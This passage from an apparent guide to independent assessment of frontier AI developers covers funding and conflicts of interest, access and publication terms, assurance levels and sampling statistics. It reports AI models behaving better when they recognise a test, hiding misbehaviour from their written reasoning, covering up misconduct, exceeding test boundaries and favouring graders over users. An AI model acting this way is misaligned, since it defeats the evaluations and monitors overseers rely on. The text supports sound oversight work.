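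**Developers pay into a shared fund.** Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that leading AI companies each contribute 0.05% of what they invest in developing general-purpose AI. They estimate this at $10 million to $50 million per company, roughly what a very large company pays its financial auditor. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors and rotate them. This comes closest to the Gujarat arrangement, but the money in Gujarat came from the researchers, so no factory could threaten to withdraw it. If contributions to an AI fund are voluntary, a company that dislikes its assessors can stop paying. The companies might also all prefer lenient assessors, so they should not control the fund's board.

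**Insurers pay.** An insurer loses money if it covers a dangerous company on the strength of a false report, so it has a reason to want accurate ones. Koivula and Tlaie describe how a group of German businesspeople founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers after a fatal explosion in 1865. It became the first of the TÜV inspection companies. But an insurer has little reason to look for harms it won't have to pay for, either because the law doesn't hold developers liable or because the policy excludes them. One failure in a widely used model could also cause claims from thousands of customers at once, and insurers may refuse to cover that risk.

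**Governments pay.** Taxpayers can fund work that nobody would buy, such as research into better tests. A government institute can also see secret intelligence about attackers, and it doesn't risk losing clients. But its budget depends on politicians, who may want national AI companies to look good. The U.S. Department of Commerce, which includes CAISI, says the center will arrange evaluations through voluntary agreements, so public funding does not give it a right of access.

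**Philanthropists pay.** METR shows that donations can support serious work without fees from developers. However, Koivula and Tlaie consider such money too unpredictable and scarce to fund a whole field. Donors also influence what an organization studies. If most of them worry about catastrophes, few assessors will have funding to check whether a chatbot makes lonely people more dependent on it.

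None of these arrangements removes every conflict of interest. For high-stakes claims, the best available option is probably to require developers to contribute money, and to have an independent body choose the assessor and pay someone else to repeat part of the assessment. Until that exists, an insurer or large buyer can improve on the usual practice by naming two or three acceptable assessors in its contract.

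### Ties that don't appear on an invoice

An assessor can refuse all fees and still have reasons to please a developer.

**Equity.** Assessors often hire former employees of AI companies, who may own shares they can't sell yet. A former Anthropic engineer with such shares could lose money if her report delays a release. Investors in the assessor matter too. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) studied two shareholders that together owned about 23.5% of Moody's. Moody's gave more favorable ratings than S&P to companies in which these shareholders had invested heavily.

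Developers give METR free access to their models, without which long tests would be expensive. METR discloses this, but readers also need to know how much the access is worth and whether the developer can withdraw it.

An assessor who hopes to work for OpenAI next year has a reason not to annoy it. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for people moving in either direction between developers and assessors. The safety consultant Robin Bloomfield told NPR that anyone with enough expertise has probably crossed paths with the companies, so the field would lose some of its most qualified people. METR already competes directly with developers for staff, according to its founder, Elizabeth Barnes. A rule that keeps people off assessments of their own former employer would be more workable than a ban on hiring them.

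METR shares a research center with some AI company staff, and has disclosed that some people who worked on one evaluation had close personal relationships with AI company employees. It has also received grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic. Readers of METR's reports on Anthropic should know about this connection, though it doesn't show that Tallinn has influenced METR's findings.

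An assessor's dependence on the company's goodwill is probably the hardest tie to remove, since an assessor without access can't do the work, whoever pays for it. METR's *Featured Research* lists 22 risk assessments. METR did only three of them without the company's involvement, all on Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. Outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release, according to Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

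Assessors with these ties can still do honest work. In 2026, METR staff spent three weeks testing the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and later spent three weeks testing OpenAI's with a colleague from Redwood Research. They found new weaknesses at both companies, and METR published reports on the work. This is better evidence of honest work than a policy on conflicts of interest, although outsiders can't tell whether an assessor has left out other findings.

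### Questions for an assessor

Somebody who has to rely on an assessment can learn a lot from a few direct questions:

- What share of your income last year came from this developer, counting free computing at its market price?
- Does any other part of your organization sell services to the developer, or help to sell its products?
- Who on the team owns its shares, used to work there, or is applying for a job there?
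- Who selected you, and did the developer approach other assessors first?
- What is the most damaging thing you have published about a developer, and did that developer work with you again?
- If the developer cut off your access tomorrow, what work could you still do, and would you be free to say that it had happened?
- Has anyone outside your organization repeated your tests and compared the results?

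## Agreeing what assessors may see and what they may publish

Private assessors usually have no legal right to see a frontier developer's models or records, so their access depends on their agreement with the developer. If the agreement doesn't let them see something, they can't draw conclusions that depend on it.

### Models, records and staff

The agreement should list the models the assessor may test, including those that only the developer's staff use. It should also cover checkpoints, the copies of a model that a developer saves during training. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problem behind the Hugging Face breach arose much earlier in development, so tests of a finished model could not have caught it. An assessor who sees only the release version can't conclude that the developer's internal use of AI is safe.

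Capability tests also need a version of the model with its safeguards off, since a model may refuse to answer even when it has the knowledge. METR (2026) received such a version from OpenAI for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol and could read the model's raw reasoning. The agreement should also specify who is responsible for containing the model during testing. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had acted beyond the intended boundaries of a test at two outside testers.

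Training data and logs matter because a developer can be wrong about its own model. In 2025 Anthropic asked METR to review its argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. Part of the argument relied on reading the models' written reasoning. A model penalized in training for reasoning openly about misbehavior may learn to leave the incriminating part out. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the models' reasoning. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic looked again when METR asked for details, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

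METR got that correction by asking a good question. An assessor with the training records could have checked them directly, and one without the records or the right to ask follow-up questions would have repeated the mistake. METR also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing went into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

The documents METR saw included the full text of Anthropic's report and a draft critique by an internal team that looks for flaws in such reports. Without internal critiques, an assessor can't tell whether managers overruled their own experts.

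METR also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, for example that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous capability. This resembles the letter a company's managers sign for their financial auditor. METR asked Anthropic to let employees read the answers, which makes giving a false answer riskier.

METR then asked to interview employees who had not yet seen the answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers on Slack and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the time METR published, it had conducted only one interview, in which it noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

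One interview is weak evidence. Suppose assessors interview randomly chosen employees with relevant knowledge, and one in ten of those employees could contradict an answer on the checklist. One interview has a 10% chance of reaching such a person, while 20 interviews have a chance of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, of reaching at least one. This assumes that employees speak freely and that the company doesn't choose who is interviewed. If the company does choose, even 20 interviews may not show whether staff have concerns that managers haven't disclosed.

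### Time and computing

The investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows how having too little time limits what outsiders can conclude. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigated the breach during three visits to OpenAI. They had so much material to examine that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. Mother Jones quotes Greenblatt as saying that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The team could still establish a good deal about what had happened, but it was much less able to rule things out, because the agents might have missed them.

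For investigations after an incident, the agreement must also require the developer to preserve evidence, because an assessor can't reconstruct the event if a person or an AI agent has deleted the logs. In October, METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up their misbehavior and that developers should protect their recording tools as critical security infrastructure.

It is easy to leave the assessor's computing budget out of a contract. METR thought that Opus 4 might reliably do software tasks lasting an hour or more if it were part of an expensive system, such as one that makes 1,000 attempts and picks the most common answer. An assessor with a small budget can't rule out capabilities that appear only when a model uses much more computing.

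### Keeping the developer's secrets

The simplest way for a developer to protect its information is to make the assessor work in its offices on its computers. METR and Redwood Research accepted this when they each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring of its AI agents in July and August 2026. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, whose OpenAI-issued devices never left the building, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

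Working on site on the developer's machines makes it hard for an assessor to copy files, but the developer may be able to see what the assessor opens and types. An employee may not want to report a problem on a machine that the employer controls. The assessor also can't take the evidence away for a second team to check, so the agreement can require the developer to keep a sealed copy of everything the assessor relied on. Without on-site access, an assessor usually can't examine systems that the developer considers too sensitive to open to outsiders over the internet.

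Competitors planning a merger may not freely share their prices beforehand, so they use a "clean team", a small group that doesn't run either business, to study the confidential figures and pass on only general conclusions. METR used a similar arrangement in its 2025 review. At first only a small team could see Anthropic's material, and METR later got permission to discuss it with the rest of its core staff. Restricting access this way reduces the risk of leaks but leaves fewer colleagues to challenge a bad interpretation of the material.

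A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer chip. It encrypts the data it works on so that even the computer's owner can't read it, and produces a signed record of which program is running. A developer could load its model's weights into an enclave, and an assessor could load secret test questions. A program they had both agreed on would run the test and release only the failure rate, so neither would see what the other had loaded.

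A secure enclave suits a fixed test much better than an investigation, because both sides have to approve the program before anyone sees its results. The assessor also needs proof that the weights in the enclave are those of the model customers use. Researchers have repeatedly broken the protection on enclave chips, especially when they could physically tamper with the machine.

Assessors need good security outside the developer's offices too. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) cover threats to both sides when an assessor works remotely. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for accessing public models and later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a developer can reasonably ask what would have happened if the key had given access to an unreleased model.

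### Redactions, vetoes and the right of reply

A developer needs to be able to stop an assessor from publishing a method of attack or a customer's conversations. The agreement should limit that power to removing confidential details. If the developer can also remove conclusions, readers can learn little from a favorable report, because they don't know whether an unfavorable one would have been published.

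METR's agreements have differed in how much control they give AI developers over what it publishes. In 2025, Anthropic reviewed METR's text with the informal understanding that it was checking for secrets rather than approving the conclusions, and it made no changes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to "review and approve" its post, which effectively gave OpenAI much broader power.

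A developer with such rights doesn't always use them to block criticism. In a published May 2026 review, METR (2026) judged that one section of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic worked with METR again on reviews that came out in October and November.

A right of reply lets the developer correct mistakes in a draft and publish its own response. Without it, an assessor may treat a misunderstanding as a finding. But drafts also change for reasons that readers can't see. An earlier version of METR's 2025 review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues with Anthropic's argument, and the published version listed 9 and 3, partly because Anthropic had improved its report. METR disclosed the earlier totals, which helps readers see that the review had an effect and that Anthropic's first draft was weaker than its published report.

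Under an unusual rule in its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo Research can publish information from a conversation with an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, according to Apollo's statement in Mowshowitz.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for two weeks in May. If Apollo's agreed access covers the monitor's records, it can look for the gap there. Otherwise it has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. The rule has a fair aim, which is to keep rumors and honest mistakes out of the report. But when Apollo asks, OpenAI learns that somebody has talked about the monitor, and perhaps who, so the engineer may decide to keep quiet.

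### The terms of seven engagements

| Engagement | What the assessor could see | Publication | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report, August to October 2025 | Full drafts, an internal critique, sample test data, written answers, one interview | Anthropic reviewed the text for secrets | METR |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report on four developers, February to March 2026 | Each company's most capable internal models with raw reasoning, and private information on how it used and monitored AI | A private report for each company, which approved what private information METR could disclose | METR |
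| METR and Redwood's test of OpenAI's monitoring, July to August 2026 | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, for three weeks | A 61-page report for OpenAI and a broad summary for the public; the assessors could not disclose redactions on their own | CNA |
| Apollo at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Selected models and checkpoints, related training data and records, and staff OpenAI chose; six people for four months | Two public reports; OpenAI may ask for redactions, though not just because a finding is unfavorable | Mowshowitz |
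| METR at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward | Findings after OpenAI removes confidential information | Mowshowitz, Boise State Public Radio |
| Transluce at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI approved in advance | As for METR | Mother Jones, Boise State Public Radio |
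| Goodfire at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published | Mowshowitz |

The four agreements OpenAI announced in November differ so much that a buyer learns very little from the term "embedded assessor". METR can set its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI selected. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, mainly helps OpenAI's researchers fix problems. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, which can make a model safer without giving outsiders much assurance.

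### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

On September 12, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give independent evaluators "employee-like access", just after Anthropic made a similar commitment. Critics say OpenAI's November agreements fall well short of his pledge.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed in October. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Transluce also said its pilot did not offer employee-like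 access.

OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list and can get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving assessors deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the claims under assessment. OpenAI's announcement, quoted by ITPro, linked the program to the White House accord. The accord asks for independent assessments but, as far as OpenAI described it, does not ask that assessors get the same access as employees.

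On the plain meaning of Altman's words, the critics are right, because employees can normally speak to colleagues without approval and read the company's messages. But OpenAI could break that promise and still give an assessor enough access to check a particular claim. Transluce doesn't need Slack to find out whether a deception test detects deception. Slack access would be much more useful to Apollo, which is supposed to find out whether models have attempted subversion anywhere inside the company. According to EconoTimes, Apollo had said earlier that the pilot's terms did not meet its standard for a credible embedded evaluation. Its later argument with OpenAI about scope was over how to apply those already narrow terms.

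OpenAI also dismissed three safety employees, who later said they feared the company was retreating from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face breach. He called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back", according to Boise State Public Radio.

The dismissals don't show why OpenAI acted, and former employees may have grievances that affect their views. But anyone can check Korbak's criticism of the terms by comparing them with the pledge, whatever his motives. His departure also shows a practical weakness in assessments, which often rely on one or two insiders who know where the records are. An agreement should therefore require the developer to replace a contact who leaves and to tell the assessor why the person left.

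### The case for narrow access

CNA cites an October 2026 Reuters report that AI companies were worried assessors would take what they learned to a competitor. A researcher who understands a training method can pass it on without copying a file, and may well work for a rival a year later.

Wide access creates security and privacy problems too. Each extra account gives attackers another way in, and internal messages contain personal matters unrelated to AI safety. Narrow access might also help a small team finish checking one claim about one training run, since a team with access to everything may spend months finding its way around.

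Most of these worries support restricting what information leaves the developer's premises more than restricting what the assessor sees there. Company laptops, clean teams and waiting periods before a job at a rival reduce the risk of a leak without hiding the records from the assessor. The argument about focus is stronger, but it supports letting the assessor choose where to look. If the developer chooses, it may steer the assessor away from a problem, perhaps without knowing the problem exists.

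### Can six people cover a frontier developer?

Anthropic gave METR what it calls employee-level access in October 2026. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company. He said they would spend most of their time keeping up with documents, and that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomed the arrangement as exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

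Six assessors working for four months have about 510 working days between them. If they spend half of that time reading records of what AI agents did, at 100 records a day, they can read about 25,500. If the records are a random sample and none shows an attempt at subversion, the assessors can conclude with 95% confidence, by the rule of three, that the rate of attempts is below about 1 in 8,500. At that rate, agents that complete a million tasks a month could still make more than 100 attempts a month.

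So six people could support a claim that subversion is rare, but not a claim that it never happens. They are more likely to find an attempt if they start with records that the company's monitors flagged, or have AI agents search the rest. But both methods have the original problem, because the assessor then has to know how much the monitors and agents miss. Six people is a more reasonable number for checking whether the company ran the tests it promised, since that may take only a few dozen documents.

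Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that access and resources achieve little if the findings don't influence the developer's decisions. An agreement can help by requiring the developer to answer serious findings in writing before it releases the model. Without such a clause, the assessor can report a weakness but may never learn whether anyone fixed it. For example, OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched all the weaknesses they found in its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

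### How to read a redacted report

Suppose a report on Model M concludes, "We found no evidence that the model evaded its monitors", and a note says that the developer removed 11 lines from the next page.

What a redaction removes matters more than its length. If the 11 lines described how the developer trains its filters, a buyer has probably lost little, but if they gave the share of agents that the monitors covered, the buyer would have little idea what the conclusion means. An assessor can help readers judge redactions, as METR did in its 2025 review. Anthropic asked METR to comment on what kind of material Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether it had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether any of the removed material affected METR's disagreements with the report. METR confirmed that the public version marked every redaction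 where it occurred. It also identified the only redactions that affected its assessment, which concerned the growth in computing and the differences between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, so readers could worry much less about the rest.

A report can have gaps that readers can't see. METR and Redwood's public summary of their work on OpenAI's monitoring, for example, could have contained redactions that they weren't free to disclose. Before relying on a report that appears complete, a reader should find out whether the agreement allowed the assessor to disclose cuts, refused requests and limits on its access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the rights to disclose such things "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as an essential part of Apollo's agreement with OpenAI.

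If the report on Model M says that the developer "declined to attest" to something an employee said, it means that the assessor heard something relevant but couldn't confirm it from the records or get the company to confirm it. The employee may still have been wrong. Before signing a contract, an insurer or large customer can ask the developer about the statement and ask to see the missing 11 lines under a confidentiality agreement.

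## Choosing how deep the assessment goes and how long its result holds

Once an assessor has access, somebody has to decide how thorough the assessment will be. A deep assessment is slow and expensive, but a shallow one may miss the problem a buyer is worried about. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026 to standardize this choice.

### The four levels

| | AAL-1 (limited) | AAL-2 (moderate) | AAL-3 (high) | AAL-4 (very high) |
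|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Access | Several versions of one system, with filters on and off; written statements from the company; a few internal documents | A partial view inside several systems; samples of training data and logs; records of decisions, incidents and computing use; staff from several departments | All models, training data, relevant staff and internal messages about safety | As AAL-3, plus logs that reveal tampering and short-notice visits |
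| Methods | Tests for dangerous capabilities; some attacks on safeguards; a few interviews | Repeating some of the developer's tests; heavy attacks on safeguards; looking for models that underperform on purpose | Constant automated monitoring; review of major decisions as managers make them | Several independent teams; hardware checks; rewards for whistleblowers |
| Can detect | Dangers that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documents | Carelessness; departures from policy; cherry-picked results | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
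| Cannot detect | Capabilities that take skill to bring out; any intentional concealment | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | Sabotaged monitoring tools or hardware; collusion | Entirely new ways to evade checks |
| Example conclusion | Three weeks of tests produced no evidence that the system reliably helps with new cyberattacks | The company's capability tests gave the same results when repeated, and it followed its release procedure | Computing records show no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | The company kept to agreed limits on training, even allowing for attempts to cheat |
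| Estimated cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Forecast in January 2026 | Possible already | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027, with prompt investment | Possibly late 2027, with prompt investment |

Brundage and colleagues describe the costs as loose estimates "with very high uncertainty". In October 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* summarized the scale as still running from limited to very high assurance.

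The levels are easiest to tell apart by what the assessor takes on trust. At AAL-1, assessors mostly believe what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves, but they assume that their samples are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them. At AAL-3, they still have to assume that their monitoring tools work and that at least one assessor is honest and competent. Only AAL-4 assessors plan for a company that will cheat whenever it can.

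Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. For example, they suggest defining the most advanced developers as companies that in the past year had a system within three months of the state of the art.

### Where two recent engagements fall on the scale

The AALs are a proposal, and no official body awards them. The levels of the engagements that OpenAI announced in November 2026 therefore have to be inferred from their published terms.

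Transluce has six weeks on site from early December. Its staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' raw reasoning. They can also see transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and documents from OpenAI's safety cases. OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access. The short duration and narrow subject suggest AAL-1, although the access to transcripts and safety-case documents is closer to AAL-2. Transluce is allowed to publish results only about released models. It plans a more complete assessment in early 2027.

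Apollo Research's pilot is roughly AAL-2 for one question, whether models try to subvert the controls on them, because it lasts four months and covers checkpoints and training records. But an AAL-2 assessment also examines the company's broader practices and includes interviews with staff who work on safety, security, policy and products. Apollo's access to staff is restricted, so its pilot is well short of AAL-2 for OpenAI as a whole, and it is closer to AAL-1 if the disputed scope stays narrow.

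The forecast that AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026 looks too optimistic as a guide to practice. In December, one of the deepest engagements yet had barely begun and did not meet the full description of AAL-2. But the forecast was only about feasibility, and most of what Apollo lacks is permission rather than technology. When Anthropic wanted METR to study how fast its AI development was speeding up, it provided sensitive internal data and interviews with researchers, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). It also redacted much of the resulting report, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this would make METR's work harder to check.

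Reaching AAL-3 in early 2027 now seems unlikely. Anthropic's partnership with Accenture may come closest in ambition, since Anthropic promises access "comparable to an employee's". But ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the details were still unsettled in September. Anthropic also pays Accenture directly, while AAL-3 requires funding from someone other than the company under assessment.

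### What 300 clean attempts can support

Suppose an assessor sends Model M 300 dangerous requests and gets no harmful answers. By the rule of three, the assessor can be 95% confident that the failure rate for such requests is below 3 ÷ 300, or 1%. At a failure rate of 1%, a million such requests would produce 10,000 harmful answers.

The true number could be much lower, even zero, but 300 attempts can't show that. To support a limit of one failure in a million requests, the assessor would need about three million attempts without a failure.

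The test requests also have to resemble real use. Suppose the assessor wrote all 300 requests in English, but a tenth of real requests are in other languages, and the model gives harmful answers to 20% of those. Even if it never fails in English, its overall failure rate is 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%. That is 20,000 harmful answers per million requests, twice the limit the test seemed to support.

Repetition causes a similar problem. If the 300 requests are 30 questions with ten wordings each, and the wordings of a question always succeed or fail together, the assessor has only 30 independent attempts and the limit is about 10%. An assessor who reports the number of attempts should therefore also say where they came from and how much they differed.

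### When the model recognizes the test

These calculations assume that a model behaves the same way whether or not it thinks somebody is testing it. There is good evidence that this assumption can fail for AI models, as it did for Volkswagen's cars.

OpenAI and Apollo Research trained o3 and o4-mini to reason about a written set of rules against covert actions, such as lying or deliberately doing badly on a test. According to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But after the training, the models more often mentioned in their reasoning that they were probably being tested.

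The researchers then changed that reasoning to find out whether it affected the model's behavior. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that covert actions increased when the researchers removed signs that the model knew about the test, and decreased when they added such signs. ZDNet Korea's *AI, 평가받을 때만 착해진다…이중적 행동 발견*, a summary written with the help of AI, puts the increase at 13.2% to 24.2%. At least part of the improvement may therefore have occurred because the model knew it was being tested. OpenAI acknowledges that this could have distorted the results.

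The problem seems to persist in newer models: OpenAI saw more signs of test recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor. Apollo reports from other joint work with OpenAI that models can increasingly favor satisfying a grader over doing what the user asked as reinforcement learning continues.

Suppose Model M gives a harmful answer to 1% of the dangerous requests it does not recognize as tests, and to none of those it does. If it recognizes none of 300 tests, its chance of passing them all is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If it recognizes 80% of them, only the other 60 can reveal a failure, and its chance of passing all 300 rises to 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%. Passing those 60 supports only the claim that the failure rate is below 5%, or 50,000 failures per million requests.

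The assessor usually doesn't know what share of tests the model recognizes as tests. Reading the model's reasoning gives only a minimum for that share, because a model may recognize a test without writing that down. An assessor with deeper access can look for signs of recognition in the model's internal calculations, or compare its behavior in tests with the developer's records of real use. If the model cheats in 0.1% of test tasks and 2% of similar real tasks, the test result can't support a claim about real use.

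*Position* (2026) argues that checks on behavior cannot verify the safety claims that governance now requires. That seems right for a claim such as "the model has no hidden goals", since a model with hidden goals might behave perfectly in every test. But the argument is too strong for a claim that a separate filter blocks certain requests, because the filter can block them whether or not the model recognizes a test.

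### How to choose a level

Brundage and colleagues say the choice should depend on how much harm a wrong conclusion could do, how strongly the company is tempted to cut corners, and what the assessment costs. In practice, somebody who has to choose could proceed like this:

1. Write down what happens if the claim is false, including harm to people outside the contract. A chatbot that gives a wrong refund costs its owner a little money, while a model that helps somebody spread a disease could kill people who have never used it.
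2. Ask what the developer would gain from a false claim. A company about to sell shares or release a flagship model has more reason to hide bad news than one describing an old product.
3. Pick the lowest level that can detect the likely kind of error. AAL-1 may be enough for an honest mistake that standard tests reveal. Carelessness inside the company calls for AAL-2, and deliberate concealment for AAL-3 or AAL-4.
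4. Compare the cost with the loss that the assessment could prevent. If the right level is too expensive or doesn't exist yet, narrow the claim, limit the use of the model or treat the claim as unproven.

For example, a hospital group wants an insurer to cover $50 million of losses from an AI agent. The insurer thinks there is a 5% chance that the developer's safety claim is false, in which case it would have to pay the full amount. It guesses that an AAL-1 assessment would catch 40% of false claims and an AAL-2 assessment 70%, and it will refuse cover if the assessment finds a problem.

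AAL-1 reduces the insurer's expected loss by $1 million (0.05 × 0.4 × $50 million) and costs about $450,000, for a net gain of about $550,000. AAL-2 reduces the expected loss by $1.75 million, for a net gain of $750,000 if it costs $1 million. AAL-2 is the better choice unless it costs more than about $1.2 million.

The answer changes if the insurer suspects that the developer would lie. An AAL-2 assessment might catch only 10% of false claims and prevent an expected loss of $250,000, much less than the assessment costs. The insurer would do better to charge more or exclude the risk. All these percentages are guesses, but writing them down at least shows which one the decision depends on.

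### Objections to the levels

The levels intentionally measure effort rather than safety, as in financial auditing. A buyer could still mistake "AAL-3" for a safety grade, so it would help to always print the level with the finding.

More seriously, effort doesn't guarantee a reliable finding. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) simulated three kinds of audit, varying how much of a model's inner workings the auditor could see, how many queries it could send, and how large a program it could train to analyze the answers.

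More queries and computing helped more than deeper access in measuring how differently a model treated two groups of people. Deeper access was decisive for catching a developer that passed off a model's response to one input as its response to another. Seeing one layer of a model's internal calculations helped a lot in detecting lies by four language models, but seeing more layers added little. More access did not always help when the lie-detection program faced kinds of lies it had not seen before.

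Two of the three experiments used small models built for the purpose, so the exact trade-offs may not apply to a frontier developer. But the experiments show that an assessor can have extensive access and still lack what they need to assess a particular claim. More queries may partly make up for access that a developer refuses to give.

One way to measure the quality of an assessment directly is to plant problems and count how many the assessor finds. Goyal and colleagues mention an earlier experiment of this kind, in which a team with a model's weights and training data discovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only prompt it did not. A reader would learn more from a score, such as 14 of 20 planted problems found, than from a label, though real problems may be harder to find than planted ones.

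The scale also doesn't clearly cover whether the people involved understand their systems. *Comprehension Audits* points out that none of the existing proposals would audit this understanding. This matters more as developers hand research to AI agents. Assessors could find every record in order at a company whose staff no longer know why their safeguards work.

Another objection is that AAL-3 and AAL-4 don't exist. Brundage and colleagues call AAL-3 very difficult at present and AAL-4 infeasible. If a law required AAL-3 tomorrow, assessors would probably use the name for something weaker. But each level combines several measures, and some of those in AAL-4 need no new technology. A developer could agree to unannounced visits and rewards for whistleblowers now, long before anyone can verify its hardware. Until the full set of measures exists, nobody should claim that an assessment has ruled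 out deception by the developer.

The cost may also favor large companies. A $1 million assessment is 0.2% of revenue for a developer that makes $500 million a year, but 20% for one that makes $5 million. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in their effort over five years. Few companies could match that, though some of the money will build capacity to assess other developers rather than pay for a single assessment.

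This objection is much stronger for a small company that adapts someone else's model than for a frontier developer, because a company that can afford to train a frontier model can usually find $1 million to have it checked. The assessment level should therefore depend on the possible harm, as it does for aircraft software, so that a small company with a low-risk product doesn't need AAL-2. A small company with a dangerous model still needs a thorough assessment, and a shared fund to help pay for it would be better than lowering the level.

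### When a finding expires

On October 22, 2026, METR and Redwood Research published their findings on OpenAI's monitoring of its agents. They assessed the system as it existed on or before July 21, three months before publication, and OpenAI was already expanding it while they worked, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

Some findings stay true for longer than others. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking each part of a company at a pace that matches how quickly it changes:

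| What can change | Examples | When to check | What happens to the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organization | Who can stop a release, how staff raise concerns, general security practices | Thoroughly, once or twice a year | It stands until the next check, unless an incident casts doubt on it |
| The situation, after an event | A new model, a large training run, an incident, a newly discovered attack | Before a release, or as soon as possible after an incident | It is on hold for the affected systems until an assessor has looked |
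| Settings | Filter thresholds, tools, hidden instructions to the model | Continuously, with automatic monitoring | It is on hold at once if the change could affect the result |

A newly discovered attack belongs in the table because it can make a finding out of date even when nothing at the developer has changed. If researchers find an attack that defeats one company's filters, assessors of similar filters at other companies should try it too, much as an airworthiness directive covers other aircraft of the same type.

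*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that embedded assessors work continuously, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes. Assessors who stay can see whether a fix still works months later, and they don't have to learn the company's systems from scratch in an emergency. Where continuous assessment isn't possible yet, the paper accepts periodic reviews as a temporary substitute, with no fixed length so that assessors can follow up on what they find. But assessors who stay may become friendly with the people they assess, so they should rotate from time to time, as lead audit partners do.

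A model's settings are the easiest part of an assessment to overlook. OpenAI ran the safety tests for its August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 at the lowest reasoning settings customers can use, because most use happens at those settings, but tested capabilities at the highest. Both choices are sensible, but a hospital that runs the model at its highest setting can't assume that the safety results apply to its use. OpenAI also notes that the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and keeps track of its work, can change how well the system performs.

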